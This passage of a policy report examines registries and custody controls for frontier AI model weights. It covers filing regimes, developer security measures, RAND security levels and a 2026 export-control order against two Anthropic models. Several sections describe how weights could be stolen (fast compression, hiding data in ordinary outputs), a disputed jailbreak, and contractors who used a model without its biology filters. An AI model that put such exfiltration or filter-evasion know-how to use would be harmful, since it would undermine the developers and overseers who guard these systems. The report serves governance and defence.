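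Private transfers would leave a weaker record. The bill defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying. A developer that supplied a new model to a government agency under a secrecy agreement could delay publishing the model report, but would have to send it to the Under Secretary by the time of the transfer. The report wouldn't need to name the agency. If the developer later gave the same version to a second agency, the developer probably wouldn't need to submit another report, because the model would no longer be new.

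Commerce could fill this gap by using its power to set minimum standards for safety frameworks. A rule could require each large developer to keep an inventory of its unpublished weights and describe who holds them. The developer could redact that part of the public framework but would have to send Commerce the full version. Under the state laws, by contrast, companies keep the redacted text themselves.

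Under the bill, the Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 FLOP threshold but not lower it. Raising it would keep the number of covered models manageable as developers used more compute. But developers also need less and less compute to reach a given level of ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Unless Congress changed the law, a model that matched today's most capable systems with a tenth of their compute could fall outside every tier.

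The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes how the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a fresh finding. A register would help officials find the model's developer quickly, but to stop every copy, they would also need to know which partners had one.

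The bill would restrict states' power to impose their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Congress could therefore replace the state registers with a single federal one before they have had much time to develop. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, pressed in August for a committee to consider amendments in September and wanted to add rules on containing models.

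### The European Union: notice of each model

The EU's AI Act applies to individual models, at a compute threshold ten times lower than the American one. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP, so notice can be due before training ends. The provider may argue that its model is less dangerous than expected for its training compute. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, and it must publish a list of models in this class while protecting trade secrets.

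These duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can check an entry by demanding documents and, if it needs to evaluate the model, requesting access to it. The American state registers lack these checks.

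Providers must also keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. This includes the model's size, architecture, training compute and method of distribution. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice with a standard form for this documentation. One field is for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash if the developer distributes the files. Another is for any earlier models that the developer modified to make this one.

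Those two fields could help officials identify a file and trace its origin. But signing the code is voluntary, and the developer gives authenticity evidence only "where available". The company keeps the completed form until an authority asks for it. The form does not require the company to tell the Commission each time another organisation receives the weights.

### China: filings by service

China's filing requirement covers generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and has no compute threshold. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers such a service to the public in mainland China must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It normally files through the regulator's provincial office. The rules exempt models that a company develops or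 uses without offering them to the mainland public.

The company describes its service and how it tested that service for prohibited content. In practice the filing works much like a licence, since officials test the service and the company waits for approval before a full public launch. A business that builds an application on another company's approved model can use a simpler registration. The regulator publishes the names of approved services and the companies behind them. It had listed 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 611 by 1 November 2025.

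Those figures aren't a count of Chinese frontier models. One company may file several services, and many small models qualify because the public can use them, while a large model that a company uses only internally may never appear. An entry for DeepSeek's own chatbot would give officials a company to contact, but it wouldn't show who had downloaded V4-Pro or where they were running it.

The regulator can warn a company that ignores the rules, order it to correct the problem, and suspend its service. For a company that depends on Chinese customers, suspension is a stronger sanction than New York's daily fine, but it would do little against someone running a private copy.

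### How close this comes to a registry

The main filings compare as follows.

| Regime | Trigger | What goes to the authority | Public record | Penalty | Weights or holder identified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, revoked 2025 | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for biological data | Training plans, test results and details of weights, to Commerce | No | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful refusal | Owner and holder |
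| California | 10^26 FLOP; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Incidents and internal-risk summaries, to the emergency office | Model reports and frameworks on company websites | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, from 2027 | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | Company, owners and contacts, to the financial regulator | List of developers | $1,000 a day for not filing | No |
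| Illinois, from 2027 | Same as New York | Same details, to the emergency agency | List of developers | $1,000 a day for not filing | No |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | 10^26 FLOP, $50 million revenue and $1 billion spending over three years | Same details, to Commerce | List of developers | $10,000 a day for not registering | No |
| European Union | 10^25 FLOP | Notice of the model, to the Commission | List of models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Model; sometimes a hash on request |
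| China | Public AI service able to influence opinion | Security assessment and algorithm details, to the internet regulator | List of services | Warnings and suspension | Service and company |

These systems already provide much of what a registry of developers needs. The public lists in New York and Illinois will make it easier to notice when a company is missing from them, and the European notices also cover individual models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as a sensible starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for collecting safety information, but a company can disclose its risk assessments without revealing who holds its weights.

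European documentation can help with identification, one of the four conditions for a governed asset, and European incident reports can help with another, losses. The FRONTIER Act would add a clear American duty to report theft. No filing system now in force keeps a current list of custodians or requires permission for each transfer, and combining the existing filings in a shared database would not change that.

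The missing list of who holds the weights of unpublished models would be fairly easy to create. New York's office could try asking for it on the disclosure form, or Congress could restore the 2023 order's question about who possesses the weights and require an update whenever a new organisation received a copy. Either approach would add names to the register, but officials would still have to check whether any unlisted organisation had access.

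## How is access to weights controlled in practice?

Controlling access to weights is mostly ordinary computer security applied to an unusually large and valuable file. The developer decides who can read the file, makes it hard for anyone else to copy it, and watches for signs that somebody has. For example, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, describes how it does this in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had added more than 100 new security controls.

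### Where the copies are

A developer has many copies of a model even if it never gives one away. Training software saves the weights at intervals so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. Researchers need copies to experiment on, and every group of chips that serves customers must hold one in memory. A 2-terabyte model takes up 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so a service running it on 10,000 of these chips has up to 400 copies at once. Officials would learn little from that number because it rises and falls with demand, while the list of sites and operators changes much more slowly.

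Serving a model to customers exposes its weights in different ways from training it, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in chip memory. Training tends to run on purpose-built clusters whose set-up the developer controls closely, while serving spreads the weights across rented chips, shared data centres and distant sites, and keeps the same file in use through millions of requests. The speaker in *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this would probably become rarer. The easiest protection is to delete the copies nobody needs and keep the rest in a few approved storage systems.

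### Who can open the file

Most employees never need direct access to the weights. Someone testing a chatbot can send it requests as a customer would, and the serving software reads the weights and returns only the answer. The people who do need it are mainly those who train the model, study its inner workings or run the servers.

At Anthropic, an employee who wants access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person to approve each request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account still needs the second approval, and every request leaves a record that investigators can check later. Two dishonest employees working together could defeat the rule, as could one dishonest employee with a careless colleague.

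An employee could also get around the approval system by changing the software that handles the weights. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to this software, and each change must carry a digital signature showing who made it. Partners that run its models must have equivalent controls, including access approval, activity logs and protection against disloyal staff. Anthropic depends on those partners to apply the controls properly on machines it doesn't own.

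### Encryption and hardware that proves what it is running

Encryption protects stored weights well because a stolen file is useless without the key, and a key is short enough to keep in a separate, heavily guarded device. Weights are harder to protect while the model runs. The chip has to calculate with the actual numbers, so the decrypted weights sit in memory, where an intruder who controls the machine may be able to read them.

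Confidential computing reduces this risk by walling off part of the memory from the rest of the machine, including its administrators. The owner of the weights also needs to know that the walled-off part is running the right software, which the hardware can prove through a process called attestation:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it.
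3. A separate server checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software.
4. If both are correct, the server releases the key that decrypts the weights.

If somebody has tampered with the software, its hash won't match the approved one and the weights stay encrypted. But attestation can't show that the approved software is free of flaws, and current chips have weaknesses too. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. And an intruder might combine several permitted operations to get data out.

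*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for stronger hardware protection built specifically for weights. Such protection could help most where a developer's model runs in a facility operated by someone else, because the developer would depend less on the staff there. But new chips take years to design, so developers will have to use existing ones for some time.

### How long a theft would take

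Because weight files are large, limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them can also help protect them. Anthropic uses such a limit and describes it as the most unusual of its controls. A 2-terabyte file contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so transferring it takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second.

| File | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
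|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes (a trillion parameters, two bytes each) | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| 0.5 terabytes (the same model at half a byte each) | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| 0.2 terabytes (100 billion parameters, two bytes each) | 27 minutes | 1.9 days |

A theft that starts in the evening at the faster speed is over before the security team arrives in the morning, while at the slower speed a team that checks its logs every day has 18 chances to notice and cut the connection. The limit needn't stop a chatbot from working, because text takes up little space. At four bytes per token, 10 megabits per second is enough for about 300,000 tokens every second. Images and video need far more bandwidth, and a developer that regularly sends whole models to partners needs a separate, supervised route for those transfers.

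As the table shows, a smaller model or a less precise copy leaves the defender much less time. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) found that compression designed for theft can make it significantly faster. The paper also studies defences, such as making weights harder to compress and embedding a hidden mark that could later identify a stolen copy.

A limit on how fast data can leave gives the defender time, but only helps if the defender uses it to detect the theft. Anthropic collects security logs centrally, uses software to look for unusual activity, and sets up decoys that no honest user would touch. An intruder might still hide stolen data among ordinary answers to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that answers came from the model, to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.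 All these measures have to apply at every site with a copy of the weights, because a strict limit at the developer's data centre does not protect a copy at a partner's.

### Five levels of security

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues created the scale that developers and their critics now use to compare these protections. Their report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), written for the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each is likely to stop:

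| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or attacking many targets at once |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

The definitions are more cautious at the higher security levels. An SL3 system "can likely" stop its attackers, while for an SL5 system someone could plausibly claim this. Ratings at the upper levels rest partly on judgement because nobody can test a developer against a top-priority operation by a major intelligence service.

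The scale covers only weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a parallel set of five levels for the know-how behind a model, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads. An employee can pass on some of it in a short conversation. A developer could therefore lose much of its lead even if it accounted for every copy of its weights.

### Where the developers stand

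Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies, terrorist organisations and untargeted attacks by states. It doesn't cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or "sophisticated" insiders, which it defines broadly to include anyone who has continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic's approval rule makes theft by these employees harder, but the company doesn't promise that its standard will stop them. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall slightly short of SL3.

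Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective 8 July) commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate the work of top research teams. But Anthropic says it can't commit to this alone, because a developer that slowed down for safety might be overtaken by less careful ones. It does promise to pursue ambitious security research and to keep logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for threats.

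Anthropic may also find it hard to tell when its models reach the point where it recommends SL4. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. Its best tests of its models' ability to automate research had become too easy.

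Outside assessments have been less reassuring. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify this, according to the version of its story published in The Jerusalem Post as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Anthropic objected to the assessments because RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

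The objection to the precise rating is fair, since an outsider can't see who approves access or how fast data can leave, but it hardly affects the main conclusion. According to Faisal, Anthropic conceded in its August report that its protection against state attackers and sophisticated insiders was not good enough, and said that no frontier developer's was. By both accounts, a determined state could probably steal the weights of leading American models.

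Less information is available about other developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some had committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment. It also found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. That is mildly encouraging, but a theft can go unnoticed, and a company that discovers one may not announce it.

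Researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Getting into a company is only the first stage of stealing its weights, and the approval rules and speed limits are meant to stop an intruder who is already inside.

### A draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force published the first draft of a detailed SL5 standard in March 2026. The Task Force is a non-profit that wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but they and their employers don't necessarily endorse the result. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

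The model would run on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building and running only software that the developer had tested and signed. Physical limits on outgoing data would apply even if every other defence failed. Anyone moving a file too large for the limit would have to carry it out on encrypted storage. Only people with the highest of five staff clearances could enter the protected areas unescorted, and even they would have to work in pairs.

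These rules would be expensive to follow. Developers sometimes train one model across several data centres, which must constantly exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the rules might make this impossible, and suggest that some training might work with storage devices delivered daily. They also doubt that a private company can vet its staff thoroughly enough without government help.

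A developer also couldn't sell online access to a model on a sealed network. The draft is mainly for companies whose models are close to automating AI research, and it assumes that such models will be worth more inside the company than as products. If so, the best-protected weights may belong to models the public has never used. A registry would miss those models if developers registered models only at release.

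The storage device is the part of the draft most useful to a registry. When an enclave strictly limits how fast data can leave, the only practical way to take out a large file is to carry it on such a device. The custodian could check for a permit at that point and record the transfer. The check would depend on the custodian's honesty, but officials would at least have a specific procedure to inspect.

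### Access to a model's abilities

All of these measures protect the file. Separate controls determine which of a model's capabilities a customer can use, as with Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic's system card, which describes tests and safeguards, presents Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is for approved customers who need to do some of that work. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2 in November 2026, when organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos.

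Neither group of customers receives the weights. Anthropic controls what each group can do by checking who the customers are and filtering requests and answers. Someone who stole the weights would face no such filters, and could use further training to remove any safeguards built into them. Mythos and Fable therefore count as two products for customer checks, but they share one set of weights to protect. A registry that listed only product names could give the impression that there are two sets.

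Someone can also misuse a model's abilities without access to its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's API. No weights were taken, but for several weeks the contractors could use models outside their assigned work. For about two of those weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

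A custody register would have shown nothing wrong during those weeks, because every copy of the weights was where it should have been. Anthropic could end the contractors' access as soon as it found out, which it couldn't have done with a stolen file, but it couldn't take back the answers they had already received. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the things to protect, partly because a rival can use them for distillation.

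### Which facts belong in a registry?

A registry could record most of the basic facts about custody of the weights without describing the defences, but it would have to keep nearly all of those facts confidential.

| Fact | Use to officials | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| Custodians of each version | Shows whom to question after a leak | Registry only |
| Sites | Allows inspections and comparison with records of computing power | Registry only |
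| Stored copies at each site | Shows when a site has more than it needs | Registry only |
| Transfers, with date, sender, recipient and hash | Explains how each custodian got its copy | Registry only |
| Security level, assessor and date | Shows which custodians need to improve | Registry only, though it could publish the date |
| Number of staff with access | Indicates how exposed a copy is | Registry only |
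| Names of those staff, network plans, speed limits and alarm settings | Lets an inspector test the defences | Custodian only; inspectors read them on site |

The details in the last row would be the most useful to a thief, who could use them to choose which employee to bribe or how slowly to copy the file. Officials don't need them in a central database, because an inspector can read them at the custodian's office and report only whether the controls work. The registry could also store the list of sites separately, so that someone who broke into one database wouldn't get both the locations and the security ratings.

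Publishing the ratings would pressure careless companies, but it would also show thieves which custodian was the easiest target. Officials should keep the ratings private at least until the weakest custodians have had time to improve. The ratings should also come from an assessor with access to internal systems, which would address Anthropic's objection to RAND's reviews.

The authority could then use the ratings to control transfers. Suppose a developer at SL3 wants to send a copy of its weights to a bank at SL2. A thief would target the bank's copy, so the developer's extra protection would be wasted. The authority could refuse the transfer until an assessor confirmed that the bank also met SL3.

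## Can the law treat model weights as controlled goods?

Export control is the main American law under which officials can already refuse a transfer. It lets them require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad, including items sent as files. In January 2025 the US government extended it to model weights for the first time, but never enforced the rule. In June 2026 the government used export control to stop people from accessing two models whose weights had never left the developer's control.

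### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Department of Commerce control exports of civilian items that also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number. The list includes physical goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

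An export can happen without anything crossing a border. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". This rule doesn't apply to colleagues who are US citizens or permanent residents. If model weights were controlled, an AI developer would therefore need a licence before a foreign researcher in its own office could open the file.

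BIS normally adds controls by publishing a rule. To act faster, it can privately notify one company by letter that a particular export now needs a licence. This "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without public comment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The rule exempted published weights, as well as unpublished weights of models less powerful than the best open-weight model. The control would therefore have covered fewer models as open-weight models improved.

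Each licence application would have named the foreign organisation about to receive a copy, so Commerce would gradually have built a partial list of foreign custodians. The rule would not have recorded copies passed between American companies.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to a summary on JD Supra. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, so in practice no developer had to apply for a licence. Lawyers still describe the rule's status differently. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it.

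In January 2026, BIS brought back a much narrower control on weights as a condition of some licences to sell AI chips to China. According to the law firm Fenwick, the exporter must verify that the buyer won't pass weights trained on those chips to anyone not already named to BIS. This amounts to a list of permitted custodians, but it covers only models trained on those chips, and BIS relies on the chip seller to check what the buyer does with the weights.

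### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the public and restricted versions of one model, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes his order that the company obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the order was necessary.

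The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) includes a log showing that automatic requests to Fable stopped working at 9:59 p.m. The government had removed a model from worldwide use in under five hours, which it could not have done if customers had held the weights.

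The government believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a company both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export control as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

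Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. It says the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

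If Sacks was right, the government had good reason to act within days, since Anthropic had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) oppose the controls but accept that a model this good at hacking could help a hostile state if its safeguards failed. But the urgency doesn't explain why Lutnick gave Anthropic no reasons and no standard to meet. If Anthropic was right, the order also did little for security, because an attacker could have used GPT-5.5 instead.

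On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). The members asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard, and what would persuade it to lift the requirement.

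Anthropic and the government were by then holding daily talks. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos to organisations named in an annex to his letter, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable remained unavailable. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

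The Commerce Department withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos had become available again first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government knew who would use it.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied partly on a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The same section provides for public notice and consultation between agencies. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, what entitled the department to skip it.

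He also relied on a regulation that lets BIS require a licence by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown says Mythos's reported hacking abilities give that concern some factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to apply the regulation to every foreign person in every country. Officials may have feared that spies would pose as customers from friendly countries. That fear would justify identity checks on customers, but it is a weak reason to bar Anthropic's own Canadian or British engineers, whose identities the company already knew.

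### Is answering a question an export?

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that an export control on AI might cover:

| What the government controls | What counts as the export | Fit with current law |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Sending the file abroad, or letting a foreign employee open it | Good |
| Dangerous answers | Giving a foreign user information needed to build or use a controlled item | Arguable |
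| Any use of a hosted model | Letting a foreign user send a request | Doubtful |

Lutnick's order extended to any use of the models, which was new. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if the company transferred no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and cloud companies had built their businesses around them.

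The deemed export rule applies only if the company "releases" technology or source code to the foreign person. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that a Fable user receives neither, because the user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release.

Commerce could reply that a rival can use distillation to recover a model's abilities from its answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can partly reconstruct the source code with effort, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The comparison is persuasive when applied to foreigners inside the United States, but less useful for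 users abroad, since shipping object code overseas can still be an export. For them, the stronger objection is that the model never leaves Anthropic's servers.

The government has a better argument about individual answers. If Mythos wrote a working attack program for a foreign user, that program might be controlled technology, and the user would certainly have received it. But Lutnick's letter named two whole models, not particular types of answers. To justify blocking every answer in order to stop a few, Commerce would have had to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was the point in dispute.

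Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, lost access to Fable and sued on 23 June. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that no export classification covered access to a hosted model. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* explains that Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no judge ruled on the merits. Commerce could still send another developer a similar letter, and that developer would know little more about its rights than Anthropic did.

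### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce clearer authority over remote use. Representative Michael Lawler introduced it in April 2025, and Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill that December. The House passed Lawler's bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate had not passed either version by mid-November 2026. In December, Senator Jim Banks said that the Senate's annual defence bill included export-control measures by McCormick and two other senators, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported, but he did not name the Remote Access Security Act.

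The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, would let Commerce require a licence when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The Secretary would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill's definition is not limited to particular countries, although one supporter described the bill in the debate as covering people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It would cover a Canadian in Toronto, and probably also a Canadian in Boston who connects to a server in Virginia.

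Lawler told the House that existing controls "do not apply to remote access". Five months later, Commerce acted as though they did. Together, the bill and BIS's three opinions make the June order hard to defend as an ordinary reading of the law. The bill doesn't prove that the order was unlawful, though, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power that an agency already has.

BIS regulated remote use of chips without waiting for the bill. A rule it issued in mid-November requires overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as China and Russia to identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (Tang, 2026). The rule covers chips and servers, so it does not settle the question about hosted models.

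### Are weights speech?

Even if Congress gave Commerce all the authority it wanted, a licensing law could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. A developer or user who challenged the law would need to establish three things:

1. The weights, or the answers the model produces, are protected speech.
2. The licence requirement restricts that speech.
3. The government's reasons or procedures are not good enough to justify the restriction.

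The best-known precedent for treating a file as speech is the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's challenge in the 1990s to export controls that required a licence to publish encryption software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that his source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the decision for a rehearing that never took place.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine, because nobody reads a trillion weights the way programmers read source code to learn each other's ideas. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. An essay in Lawfare argues instead that language models deserve the strongest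 protection because they are made from expression and produce more of it. That seems a better argument for protecting what a model produces than for protecting the file, since a law on exporting printing presses would not normally count as censorship even though presses also produce speech.

The case for protecting a model's answers is stronger. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on the public's right to receive information from any source and on the developer's editorial choices about training data and safeguards. The law professor Alexander Tsesis doubts that the First Amendment covers the output of a machine with no intentions or consciousness, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech* (2026). But a right to receive information belongs to the reader, so it may not matter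 whether anything conscious wrote the text. On this view, the June 2026 order raised a more serious free-speech problem than the Diffusion Rule, because the order stopped Americans from reading a model's answers, while the rule would have stopped companies from sending a file abroad.

If weights or answers are speech, a licence requirement looks like a "prior restraint", a rule that makes speakers get official permission in advance. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher put limits on open release and on API access in this category. The government would reply that it is regulating what a model can do, such as break into computers, and not the ideas it expresses. If a court agreed, it would apply a more lenient test, under which the rule must serve an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. A ban on sending one set of weights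 to a hostile state might pass that test, but a worldwide ban on every use of a model, with no published reasons, would be much less likely to.

### A licence that could survive in court

Vagle thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. This is sensible because a court might not answer the question until years after the system began. If the protections were missing and the court decided that weights were speech, it could strike down the whole system.

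The Supreme Court set out the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Court ruled that the board must either approve a film within a short, fixed time or go to court to stop it. The board must prove its case there, and the court must decide quickly. In other cases, the Court has required licensing officials to follow narrow, objective standards so that they can't refuse permission simply because they dislike the applicant.

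For model weights, this would mean publishing the criteria for a licence, such as a score on a specified test of hacking ability, and setting a deadline for each decision. If Commerce refused a licence, it would have to give reasons and quickly defend them before a judge, who could hear secret evidence in private. The June order did none of this. It applied "until further notice", and the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual rules on challenging government agencies in court.

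Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could at least set the criteria under existing law. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a temporary classification, 0Y521, for newly important items that aren't yet on its control list. BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish them under that classification, so that every developer would know which models need a licence.

### Records that would have allowed a narrower order

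A verified list of customers, like the one annexed to the letter of 26 June, would have helped the most. Anthropic already had to approve each organisation that used Mythos, so if Commerce had held an up-to-date list on 12 June, it could have exempted trusted customers in the first letter and spared them two weeks without the model.

To sort Fable's users by nationality, Anthropic would have needed something like a passport check for each one, and giving the government the results would have created a vast file on who uses AI. Many users also don't deal with Anthropic directly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies build models into their own products and automated agents, so a foreign employee may use Fable without logging in to it. Anthropic could record the business customer, but only that customer would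 know who its users were. Anthropic could more easily record each customer's country, which would be enough for an order limited to, say, China and Russia, although some users would disguise their location.

Anthropic could have used its staff records to protect its foreign researchers from the start. Rozenshtein warns that a ban on foreign nationals might exclude the people needed to fix the problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70% of technical staff at leading developers were born abroad, and conclude that such a ban would lock out most of their engineers. That overstates the effect, because many of those engineers are now citizens or permanent residents. A developer could tell a registry how many foreign nationals on its staff had access to the weights, while keeping their names in its own records.

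If Commerce had held results for Fable and GPT-5.5 on the same hacking tests, with and without known jailbreaks, it could have checked Anthropic's claim that the two had similar abilities, which was the main factual dispute. It could then have restricted both models or neither. The registry that McKernon and colleagues designed in 2024 would not have guaranteed comparable results, because it lets each developer choose its own tests.

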